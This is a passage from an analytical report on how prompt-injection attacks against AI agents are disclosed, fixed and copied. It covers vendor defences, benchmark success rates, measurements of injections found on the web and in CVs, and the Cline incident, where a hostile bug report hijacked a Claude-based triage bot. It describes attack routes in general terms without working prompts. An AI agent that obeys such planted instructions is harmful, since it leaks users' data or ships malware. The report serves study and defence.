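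Piao and colleagues also collected vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, and two said they could not patch it. Some of these objections give researchers a reason to build a more complete exploit. If a vendor won't accept a report without proof of harm, the researcher has to show stolen data, not just a model following a stranger's instruction. Anthropic's request to Guan had the same effect.

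The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and some vendors will have changed them since. Companies were updating them quickly, with 70% of the policy changes that mentioned AI made in 2023 and 2024. Piao and colleagues also could not examine private programmes or check whether vendors followed their own rules. They classed Anthropic among nine active supporters of AI reports, but it published no advisory about Guan's report.

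### Whether publication prompted the repairs

In seven of the nine demonstrations in the first table, the vendor had fully or partly fixed the flaw before publication. The same is true of five of the 15 products in Rehberger's series, and a sixth was fixed on the day of publication. Public reaction did not prompt the fixes made before publication.

A private report was sometimes enough to get a flaw fixed. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in 11 days, two months before Rehberger published. Google fixed its Gemini coding tool after a private report from the security company Aikido, according to CyberScoop. These vendors faced little immediate threat of publicity, although they knew the researchers would probably publish eventually.

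In other cases, an upcoming conference may have helped prompt repairs, as it seems to have with the Jeep. Salesforce made its repair four weeks before Black Hat. But under coordinated disclosure, vendors tend to make repairs before the public demonstration anyway, so we can't infer from the timing alone whether a vendor was worried about publicity.

The effect of publication is easier to judge when the vendor had not already acted. Zenity demonstrated attacks on Microsoft Copilot at Black Hat in 2024, and Bargury wrote a year later that they still worked. Google left the invisible-character problem in its models for at least four months after Rehberger's series. In both cases, a well-known researcher publicly embarrassed a very large company, with little visible result.

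The coding agent Windsurf is a weaker example of the same pattern. Rehberger published four posts about it in August 2025. On 1 August, the security company HiddenLayer had reported a separate flaw to Windsurf that leaked a project's secrets even when the user had turned off automatic execution. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) records no response by 18 September, and HiddenLayer published in October. Windsurf may have treated other researchers better. Tenable (2025) was discussing possible fixes for a different flaw with Windsurf in early September, but was still asking for an update four days before its planned publication date.

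Cline is the clearest case of publicity working. Its maintainers left private reports of a flaw unanswered for weeks, then fixed it within an hour of its publication in February 2026, though an attacker still struck soon afterwards.

Schneier's case for full disclosure assumes that bad publicity can make a repair worthwhile for the vendor. That fits Cline, where the repair was quick and removed nothing useful to users. It fits less well when the repair would stop an assistant from reading email or a coding agent from running programs. Customers who want those features may leave if they lose them, and for most companies that is a bigger threat than a critical blog post. Publicity about agents therefore probably works best on ordinary mistakes in the software around the model, and on vendors who have ignored a report they could easily act on.

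Publishing an exploit can also help after the flaw has been fixed. Amazon fixed the flaw in its coding agent in July 2025 but didn't issue an advisory until 7 October, after Rehberger had published. We can't be sure that his August post prompted the advisory, but before the post, customers with an old version had little way of knowing that they needed to update.

In September 2026 researchers published eight flaws that let a malicious project run commands through seven coding agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that four of the flaws were still unpatched. Publishing the flaws gave attackers some help, but it also gave users of those agents a reason to stop opening strangers' projects until a patch arrived.

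## Whether agents have become harder to hijack

A vendor can block every attack that researchers demonstrate and still sell an agent that is vulnerable to the next one, as happened to Google with Gemini's calendar invitations. Agents have become safer in general only if they also resist attacks their makers haven't seen.

Vendors have responded to prompt injection by blocking known attack texts, training models to resist whole classes of attack, and limiting what a hijacked agent can do. Blocking a text is quickest, but limiting an agent's powers can also protect users against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

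### Blocking a known attack

Google does all of this for Gemini in Workspace, its set of office programs. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the quickest repair, a "point fix". Engineers change a setting so that the software around Gemini removes text matching a particular pattern. This is faster than retraining a model, but a reworded attack may still get through.

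Detectors cope better with rewording. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes models that filter malicious instructions out of emails and files. Anthropic uses similar detectors, which it calls probes, to inspect what a tool returns before the agent acts on it. But detectors miss some attacks, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot copy them into new documents, which could spread them further. According to Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Microsoft had been given 144 days to work on the problem and still had no defence that covered the whole class of attack.

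### Training the model to resist

Google turns newly reported attacks into training material. Its staff collect them from their own testers, from outside researchers who report privately for a reward, and from public sources such as blogs and social media. They reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, and catalogue it by technique and harm. A system called Simula then generates variants. Google retrains its detectors on some of these and keeps others for testing. It also trains Gemini itself on new attacks and their variants. Finally, it attacks programs such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence to measure the defence's effect.

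Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no figures. The held-back variants are a good test of whether a detector has merely memorised its examples, but a weaker test of how it would handle a new kind of attack, because every variant is based on an attack Google already knew about.

OpenAI uses automated attackers to test its models. In December 2025 it announced an update to the agent in its Atlas browser, including a retrained model, after its automated testing found a new class of attack. By August 2026 it had GPT-Red, a model that learned to attack other models through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker is the user, worked on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's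 tests of indirect injection, the success rate was 3.77%.

Training lowers the odds of a successful attack but doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models give more weight to a text's style than to the labels marking its source. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

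### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Limits enforced by ordinary software work whether or not the model notices the attack. Gemini's software doesn't load images from outside addresses, which closes one route for leaking data. The user must also confirm some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. Google's "tool chaining" policies restrict how an agent can combine its tools. Such a policy might stop an agent from sending a file straight after reading a stranger's email.

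Anthropic built a limit like this into the tool that Claude uses to open web pages. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it or a search had returned it, which was meant to stop a malicious page from making Claude send private information to an address the attacker chose. In 2026, Ayush Paul found that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and his test site used this to obtain the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed Claude's ability to follow those links. A gap in a rule like this is much easier to close permanently than a weakness in a model.

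Asking the user for approval offers less protection than it seems to. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that at one point asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. People who have already approved dozens of requests tend to approve the next one.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which combines its probes with a second model that blocks dangerous actions. Auto mode would have stopped 89% of the commands in the study. Anthropic made it the default for most Claude Code plans that month. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with 72 indirect injection scenarios. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models running auto mode.

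Later in August, Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude from doing so. A reader pointed out to Willison that the attacker had set a trap in the files around Claude rather than getting it to follow hidden instructions, so this wasn't a classic prompt injection. The distinction is fair, but it matters little to a programmer whose computer is running malware. Rehberger advises people to run unattended agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and none of the owner's passwords. A sandbox limits the damage from both kinds of attack.

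### Test results from 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions, carried out all the tests in the table except the browser test, which Anthropic ran itself. The 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the July 2026 figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, and the September figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Each test used different attacks, so the rows do not form a trend.

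| Test | Agent | Attempts | Did the attacks adapt to the defence? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1, 10 and 100 | No | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, for coding, computer use and other tools | 1 and 15 | No | 3.1% and 20.0% |
| The same | Claude Opus 5, for the same tasks | 1 and 15 | No | 0.2% and 2.0% |
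| Larger version of that benchmark, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, for the same tasks | 1 and 15 | No | 0.1% and 1.0% |
| Automated attacker, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 operating a computer, with probes | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Partly | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Stronger automated attacker, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 writing code, with probes | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Partly | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
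| Browser test, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 with auto mode | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No | None |

In the coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, adapts only partly. Gray Swan lets it practise on the test scenarios against earlier models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones.

Claude Opus 5's results show how much a score depends on the test. In July, Shade hijacked it in 0.56% of coding attempts without probes. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.68%, and a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts. The rise to 2.68% was probably mostly because Anthropic began including cases where its system hands a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, after the request triggers a filter for dangerous cyber requests. Gray Swan had trained the stronger Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Probes reduced its success rate to 18.21%, but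 it still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

The same handover explains most of Fable 5.1's failures. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack hijacked the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. This result may slightly overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the filter could have passed on the most dangerous attacks and left it the easier ones. Still, the filter, which was meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1, was sending users' work to a model that was easier to hijack.

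Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive, since real attackers risk detection with every attempt and usually don't know their target's exact set-up. I find this persuasive for an agent inside a company's private systems, but less so for a popular coding agent, which attackers can install themselves and practise on for as long as they like.

The best evidence of progress comes from giving different models the same test. In July, Shade hijacked Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of coding attempts and Opus 5 in 0.56%. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the rate fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. But attacks developed against older models work best on those models, so part of the improvement may disappear once attackers have practised on the new one. Anthropic also retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The 2025 figures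 in the table appear to come from that benchmark, which would mean a large improvement on the same attacks in less than a year.

Progress has been uneven between vendors. On the September benchmark, 9.2% of attackers given 15 attempts hijacked Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from a company other than Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% hijacked most of the others. Some of those models may have had extra safeguards on, while the Claude models had none designed specifically for prompt injection, so the comparison isn't obviously biased towards Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

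Which model is harder to hijack can depend on the test. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better than Sol, with 2.94% of attacks succeeding against Luna and 3.77% against Sol. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, Luna did far worse. Given 15 attempts, 43.9% of attackers succeeded against Luna, compared with 20.0% against Sol.

Public challenges can be misleading too. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. But according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures from April, attacks on the same model succeeded in about 80% of browser tests without safeguards and 7% with them. Irarrázaval's assistant had explicit instructions never to reveal secrets in response to an email, and many of the participants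 were presumably amateurs. The result is encouraging about casual attackers but provides little evidence about skilled ones.

### Repeated attempts at a low success rate

A success rate of 1% sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even a perfect test score may leave a substantial risk. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts, as in the Trajectory Labs test, would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

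Attempts are often not independent. Suppose one agent in 100 always falls for an attack and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but repeating the attack 100 times on every agent still hijacks only one of them. Real results show some of this effect. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give an attacker about a 99% chance of hijacking Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Similarly, Shade's 0.56% success rate against Opus 5 would imply at least one success in about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios, but it succeeded in only 13.

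Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts than on the first, unless the vendor notices the failures and blocks that person.

An attacker who doesn't care whom they hijack has an easier task than one who targets a single agent, such as a bank's. If they send one email to 1,000 people whose agents each have a 1% chance of obeying it, they will hijack about ten agents on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If all the agents run on the same model, the email may well hijack hundreds of them or none.

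### How much credit public demonstrations deserve

Public demonstrations were only one of the pressures on vendors to make agents harder to hijack. Over the same period, researchers also reported flaws privately, vendors attacked their own products, and customers wanted agents they could leave unattended. We therefore can't credit the demonstrations just because agents improved after them.

Google's catalogue is the clearest evidence that demonstrations contribute to defences. In the post, Gavish lists publicly disclosed attacks as one of the catalogue's four sources, alongside human testers, automated testers and the bounty programme, but doesn't name a particular demonstration or say how much of the catalogue comes from each source.

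Google's 2025 post mentions EchoLeak two days after Microsoft published its advisory, but only to explain that the attack didn't apply to Gemini, which already refused to load outside images. The mention shows that Google was paying attention, but it isn't evidence that EchoLeak changed Gemini. The post also thanks Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, the researchers behind the calendar-invitation attacks, two months before they published. Their private report had evidently already helped Google, although Google probably knew that a public talk would follow.

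Published research has had a more visible effect on how vendors test their agents. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated attacker that Google adapted from a method published by Mehrotra and colleagues in 2024. Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give "a false sense of security", citing a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues which showed that adaptive attacks defeat defences that had looked strong. Gray Swan developed its indirect injection benchmark from its public competitions, with help from the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. Better tests don't protect anyone by themselves, but without the stronger Shade, Anthropic would still have reported attack success rates of a few per cent for Opus 5.

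Vendors don't always accept that an outsider prompted a change. Anthropic refused Paul a bounty, saying it had already found the gap in Claude's web tool. Even if that's true, Anthropic had not closed the gap when Paul found it, so his report may have led to an earlier fix. OpenAI credited its internal testing for the Atlas update. Outsiders can't easily check either company's claim.

Commercial motives are easier to see. When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said this excited him more than its other scores. Claude Code's auto mode also saves programmers from approving every step, so Anthropic would have had a reason to build it even if nobody had ever hijacked Claude Code on stage. VentureBeat compared what AI developers published early in 2026 and found that only one developer showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts.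 Customers comparing agents on security have a reason to ask the others for the same figures.

No maker of AI agents seems to have linked a lasting design change to a named public demonstration as plainly as Cisco linked its new router checks to Michael Lynn's talk. I think demonstrations probably sped up the work of making agents harder to hijack, mainly by showing vendors kinds of attack they had missed, while automated testing now accounts for many of the attacks found. Google could help settle the question by publishing how many attacks in its catalogue came from each source, and how many of the public ones its own testers had already found.

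## Which published agent attacks have been copied

By the end of 2025, researchers had published dozens of working attacks on AI agents, many designed to steal data. If criminals had copied these attacks widely, copies should have started appearing in web pages, emails and software projects. Several groups have searched for prompt injections on a large scale and found thousands, but few resemble the researchers' more advanced attacks.

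### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's staff first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. They then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and checked the results by hand. The extra steps were necessary because most of the initial matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

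Many of the real injections were fairly harmless. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, while others were instructions to recommend a business or leave the site alone. A small number were written to steal data, and some to delete files from the user's computer, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google did not find significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025.

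Google reports that malicious injections became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

The search could not have found copies of some of the best-known attacks. EchoLeak arrived by email and the attacks on Gemini by calendar invitation, and Common Crawl contains neither. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Even on ordinary web pages, Google's first step would have missed an injection that avoided the familiar phrases. The search is good evidence that people were not pasting researchers' data-theft prompts into public websites in large numbers, but we can learn little from it about private email and documents.

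### Thousands of injections, 54 templates

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the counts missing from Google's post. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases, and added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected machines directly. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as prompt injections. Of these, 12,075 came from Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

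The table shows what the injections were meant to do. Some had more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Aim of the injection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the AI's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 17% |
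| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but a site owner who makes a data-collecting program output random numbers may only want to keep it off the site. Site operators were responsible for about 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Most of the conflict on these pages is between publishers and the companies that collect their content.

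The researchers sorted the injections into 363 templates, or stock wordings, and 54 of these covered 95% of cases. A template can be common because many sites copied it or because one website repeats it on hundreds of pages. Four of the ten most common templates appeared on only one host each. Two others appeared on 373 and 1,018 hosts, which is better evidence that wording spreads between sites, although shared server software could have the same effect.

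The site owners were probably not copying the agent demonstrations of 2025. About 99% of the injections tell the model to drop its current task, a trick that Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro described in a 2022 paper. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages archived around October 2024, 66% already contained an injection, months before anyone had published EchoLeak or hijacked Gemini with a calendar invitation.

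The search may also exaggerate how much people reuse published wording. The researchers took their phrases from papers, blog posts and public demonstrations, then generated variations, so they were most likely to find injections that resembled published ones. Even so, they found only 13 attempts at data theft, nine of which merely asked an AI system to reveal its hidden instructions. The search's bias makes this scarcity stronger evidence that few people had copied published data-theft attacks. But the snapshot dates from only about two months after the Black Hat talks of August 2025, which left criminals little time to copy them.

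Copying these injections word for word would not achieve much. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, presenting each page in four formats. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. The models had no tools, so the test measured whether an injection could change a summary, not whether it could make an agent do damage.

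### Hidden instructions in CVs

Job applicants have taken up prompt injection far more widely than website owners. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) flagged hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 CVs, about 1%. About 86% of the flags were correct, so roughly 1,750 of these CVs probably did contain injections, and the detector will have missed others. The rate is about a thousand times the one Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages.

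David C of the National Cyber Security Centre used this trick to explain prompt injection. Applicants could have learned it from a researcher, a news story or a friend, so we can't trace their use of it to any particular demonstration. But like the Kia theft method, the trick is easy to copy and might benefit whoever copies it. An attack that steals a company's files is harder to carry out, and the attacker still has to find a use for the files.

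### Evidence from security companies and from agents in use

Phrase searches will miss injections that attackers have disguised. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found disguised injections and others that change dynamically in the company's own internet data, and describes them in *Fooling AI Agents*. Khodayari and colleagues point out that the report does not estimate how common pages with such injections are.

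Forcepoint, another security company, found the same templates on several websites. Forcepoint's researchers argue in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* that the shared templates "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". That is possible, but unconnected people copying the same example would leave the same pattern. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both sell defences against such attacks, so they have an interest in making the threat sound serious. Their examples can still be real, and are better evidence than their predictions.

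The largest measurement from the second half of 2026 is in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses pages that a browser agent read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. After checks by several AI models, the team kept 32,187 pages with injections. The collection includes emails and shared documents, which Google's search could not cover.

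The collection shows no steady growth in injections. Chen and colleagues recorded 13,500 distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025, then 4,281, 7,437 and 3,761 in the first three quarters of 2026, the last counted only to 21 September. These figures don't measure the number of attacks, because the researchers examined only a sample of some kinds of page and counted each text only when it first appeared. But they don't support the idea that each year's conference talks set off a wave of new injections.

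Data-theft attempts were less rare here than on the public web. In the full collection, 6,887 of the 38,675 injections tried to extract data. The collection includes 6,488 examples from an earlier benchmark, but even if all of those were data-theft attempts, at least 399 others came from pages the agent had read, compared with 13 in the study by Khodayari and colleagues. We don't know how many of these were criminal. Researchers and curious users also write hostile pages to test agents, and some of the injections resemble those in InjecAgent, a set of test attacks that academics published in 2024.

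Chen and colleagues then tried the injections on seven models acting as agents. Between 0.5% and 4% of attacks succeeded with the original wording, rising to between 31% and 95% when an automated attacker could revise the wording over as many as 64 attempts. Someone who copies an injection will therefore usually fail, but someone who understands why it works and can practise on the target may well succeed. An explanation of a technique may be more useful to a capable attacker than the exact text.

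Some criminals are using prompt injection for ordinary fraud. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found two live campaigns. One used a page posing as software documentation to try to make coding agents pay $3 for a worthless licence key, and the other used a site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent with 26 models. Four models made the payment. Two judged the fake cryptocurrency site genuine, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. Mascellino mentions no confirmed victims. Both campaigns used hidden text, as many researchers had, but neither clearly copied a particular demonstration.

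The best sign that criminals are studying the demonstrations is in their own forums. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminals discussing, developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports prices starting at about $150 a month. The researchers who hijacked Gemini published an attack that hid injections in calendar invitations in August 2025. Almost a year later, Proofpoint, which also sells defences, called the technique novel and said it expected organisations to see it within months. The sellers may well have got the idea from the researchers, although an advertisement doesn't show that the tool works or that anyone has used it.

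### Cline, December 2025 to February 2026

The best-documented attack of this kind involved Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set Claude up to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run programs while sorting them.

In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan found that a hostile bug report could take control of Claude. An attacker could then reach the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions and send malware to Cline's users as an official update. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the malicious instructions in every one of Khan's tests, although most single attempts against it had failed in Gray Swan's benchmark.

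Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, sent a message to Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and emailed once more on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply.

Khan published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after reporting them to Cline. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Cline later told Khan that its slow response had been unacceptable.

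On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have credentials that could still publish Cline. Khan passed the claim on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced every credential, checked all releases since December and found none that were unauthorised.

Cline's staff had deleted the wrong credential for npm, the service that distributes the command-line version of Cline, and the page they used to check their work did not list the one they had missed. At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining credential to publish an altered version. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security company StepSecurity noticed the release 14 minutes later. But Cline did not publish a clean version until 11:23 am, and withdrew the altered one seven minutes later, according to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

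StepSecurity estimated about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours (The Hacker News, 2026). The number of people affected was probably lower, since automated systems also download packages. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without asking. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the release did not start its background service. Cline says the attack did not affect its code editor extensions.

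The harm was small mainly because of what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could have used the same access to put password-stealing software on every one of those computers.

### How the attacker learned of the flaw

Khan's post appeared eight days before the malicious release, so it would be natural to assume that the attacker had read it. Michael Bargury of Zenity suspected this too, until he checked the archived records of activity on GitHub. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that an unknown person had filed a hostile bug report with Cline on 28 January, 12 days before the post. (It was still 27 January in the eastern United States.)

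According to Khan's timeline, he saw suspicious failures in Cline's automated builds between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that somebody had tampered with them. The attacker therefore probably had the credentials before Khan published his post. A reader of the post would have had only about half an hour to use the flaw before Cline removed the automation.

The attacker still probably learned of the flaw from Khan. Khan had tested his exploit on a copy of the project to avoid attacking the real one, but he left the copy public, so anyone on GitHub could see his tests from 2 January onwards. The hostile bug report also reused a program name that Khan had invented for those tests, which suggests copying. Bargury concludes that the attacker found Khan's test copy, probably by monitoring his public activity.

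The attacker could also have learned of this type of flaw elsewhere. The security company Aikido had already described the same mistake in other projects that used AI agents on GitHub. Bargury found that a day earlier the same account had used a different method to attack a test project belonging to the software company New Relic, so the attacker was evidently searching for weak automation. They might have found Cline without Khan, but that would not explain the invented name. Cline's post-mortem does not discuss how the attacker learned of the flaw.

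Khan may also have helped the attacker by publishing Cacheract, an attack tool that he had released earlier and kept up to date. The suspicious failures looked to him as if Cacheract had caused them. If he is right, the attacker copied a researcher twice, both times from something other than the post that eventually forced the repair.

The post could have led the attacker to act sooner, because Cline's announcement that it was replacing its credentials gave anyone who held one a reason to use it soon. But without the post, Cline would probably have kept ignoring Khan, and the attacker would have kept access to everything they had stolen. After the post, Cline replaced the credentials for its editor extensions, which have far more users than the 4,000 downloads suggest. The malicious release was possible because Cline missed one credential, even after Khan had passed on a warning that some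 still worked.

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because New Relic had invited people to test its project and the release did little damage. That is plausible, but the attacker has not come forward, and nobody has proved that the same person carried out both the January attack and the February release. Even a researcher with good intentions should not have installed software on thousands of strangers' computers.

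A researcher who needs a realistic copy of a project can easily avoid Khan's mistake by keeping the copy private until the vendor has fixed the flaw.

### Ordinary software flaws in agent tools

Only the first stage of the Cline attack depended on fooling a model. The attacker could then exploit an ordinary weakness in the project's automation, which let the part that read strangers' bug reports alter files used by the part that published releases. Khan says none of the individual techniques was new.

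Other flaws in agent tools don't involve fooling a model. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* lists one in a task board that Cline's command-line version uses. The board did not check where connections came from, so any website a programmer visited could read the board's data or take over the agents running on the programmer's computer. The vendor can fix this permanently by adding that check.

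Attackers have copied published exploits for ordinary software flaws. Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents. Older versions had a flaw that let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. The developers released a patch on 31 March 2025, and the security company Horizon3.ai published the technical details on 9 April. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May, so attacks had begun by then, 26 days after the details were published.

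In June the security company Trend Micro reported that attackers were using publicly available exploit code to break into Langflow servers and add them to Flodrix, a botnet, or network of hijacked machines, that can flood websites with traffic. This is much better evidence that attackers copied a published attack than anyone has found for a prompt injection, because they ran the released code itself rather than just using a similar idea.

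Criminals had good reasons to copy the Langflow exploit and ignore EchoLeak. Microsoft had repaired Copilot on its own servers before anyone published EchoLeak, so an exact copy would have failed against every customer. Langflow's users had to install the patch themselves, and many had not. The Langflow exploit also did not depend on a model following malicious instructions, and botnet operators already knew how to profit from a hijacked server. These differences fit Allodi and colleagues' account of bulk attackers.

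Coding agents are an attractive target for both kinds of attack because a programmer's computer often holds credentials for software that many other people use. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports Google's view that the rapid adoption of these tools has greatly increased the risk to the software supply chain, the outside code and tools that developers rely on. More such attacks would not by themselves show that criminals had learned prompt injection from researchers. An investigator would first have to check whether the attacker had manipulated a model or had only exploited a conventional flaw in the surrounding software.

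## How the benefits and harms compare for agent exploits

Investigators have found few criminals copying the prompt injections that researchers publish, so publication seems fairly harmless. It may also do little good, because vendors can't fully fix the weakness these attacks exploit. Security researchers who agree about this weakness still disagree about whether to publish.

### Cox, Miessler and Bargury on publishing prompts

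Many companies now sell "AI red teaming", in which they attack a client's AI system to find its flaws. Some publish the prompts they use. In November 2025 the security researcher Susanna Cox condemned this practice in a post called "AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem". (OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping useful information from an adversary.) In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Daniel Miessler (2025) quoted much of the post and disagreed with it.

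Cox argued that nobody can patch prompt injection, because a system hardened against even 50,000 prompts is still open to an almost unlimited number of variations. Publishing a successful prompt therefore gives attackers a tested starting point without helping defenders. Cox (2026) adds in *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work* that slightly varying a published prompt will almost always produce a new attack.

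Cox cites two pieces of mathematical work in support. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that the space of possible attacks on a neural network is too large for anyone to test completely. The paper draws mostly on image-recognition networks, so it applies to agents only by analogy. As a partial defence, Cox and Bunzel recommend testing with a carefully chosen set of substitute networks, to cover more attacks and make attacks harder.

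The other is a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute. As Cox describes it, the proof shows that every guardrail has some prompt that breaks it. It doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find that prompt, and a guardrail that takes longer to break still gives better protection. Cox recommends working out the likely attacks in advance and monitoring the system continuously, which will also miss some attacks.

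Miessler accepts that no defence will stop every attack, but thinks one that stops 50% to 90% of them is well worth having. He thinks defenders build better defences when they know how the attacks work, and he doubts that publication teaches attackers much. He argues that anyone who wants to attack on a large scale has long known how to build a program that combines and varies prompts, and says he can now get an AI model to design one with a single request.

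He compares Cox's case with old objections to Metasploit, a public toolkit of exploits. He says his AI system's research gave mixed results that leaned towards public tools helping defenders. That research was largely AI agents arguing each side, so it is weak evidence compared with Cyentia's finding that attacks began earlier when exploit code came out before a patch.

Miessler and Cox disagree less about actual practice than it seems. Miessler says the testers he knows never publish a prompt that worked against a customer, and share only the technique or the type of attack. Attackers would want those working prompts most, so withholding them already addresses Cox's most serious complaint, at least among testers who do so.

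The basic technique of prompt injection was never likely to stay secret. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. It was already in the news by the time Preamble published its report on 22 September.

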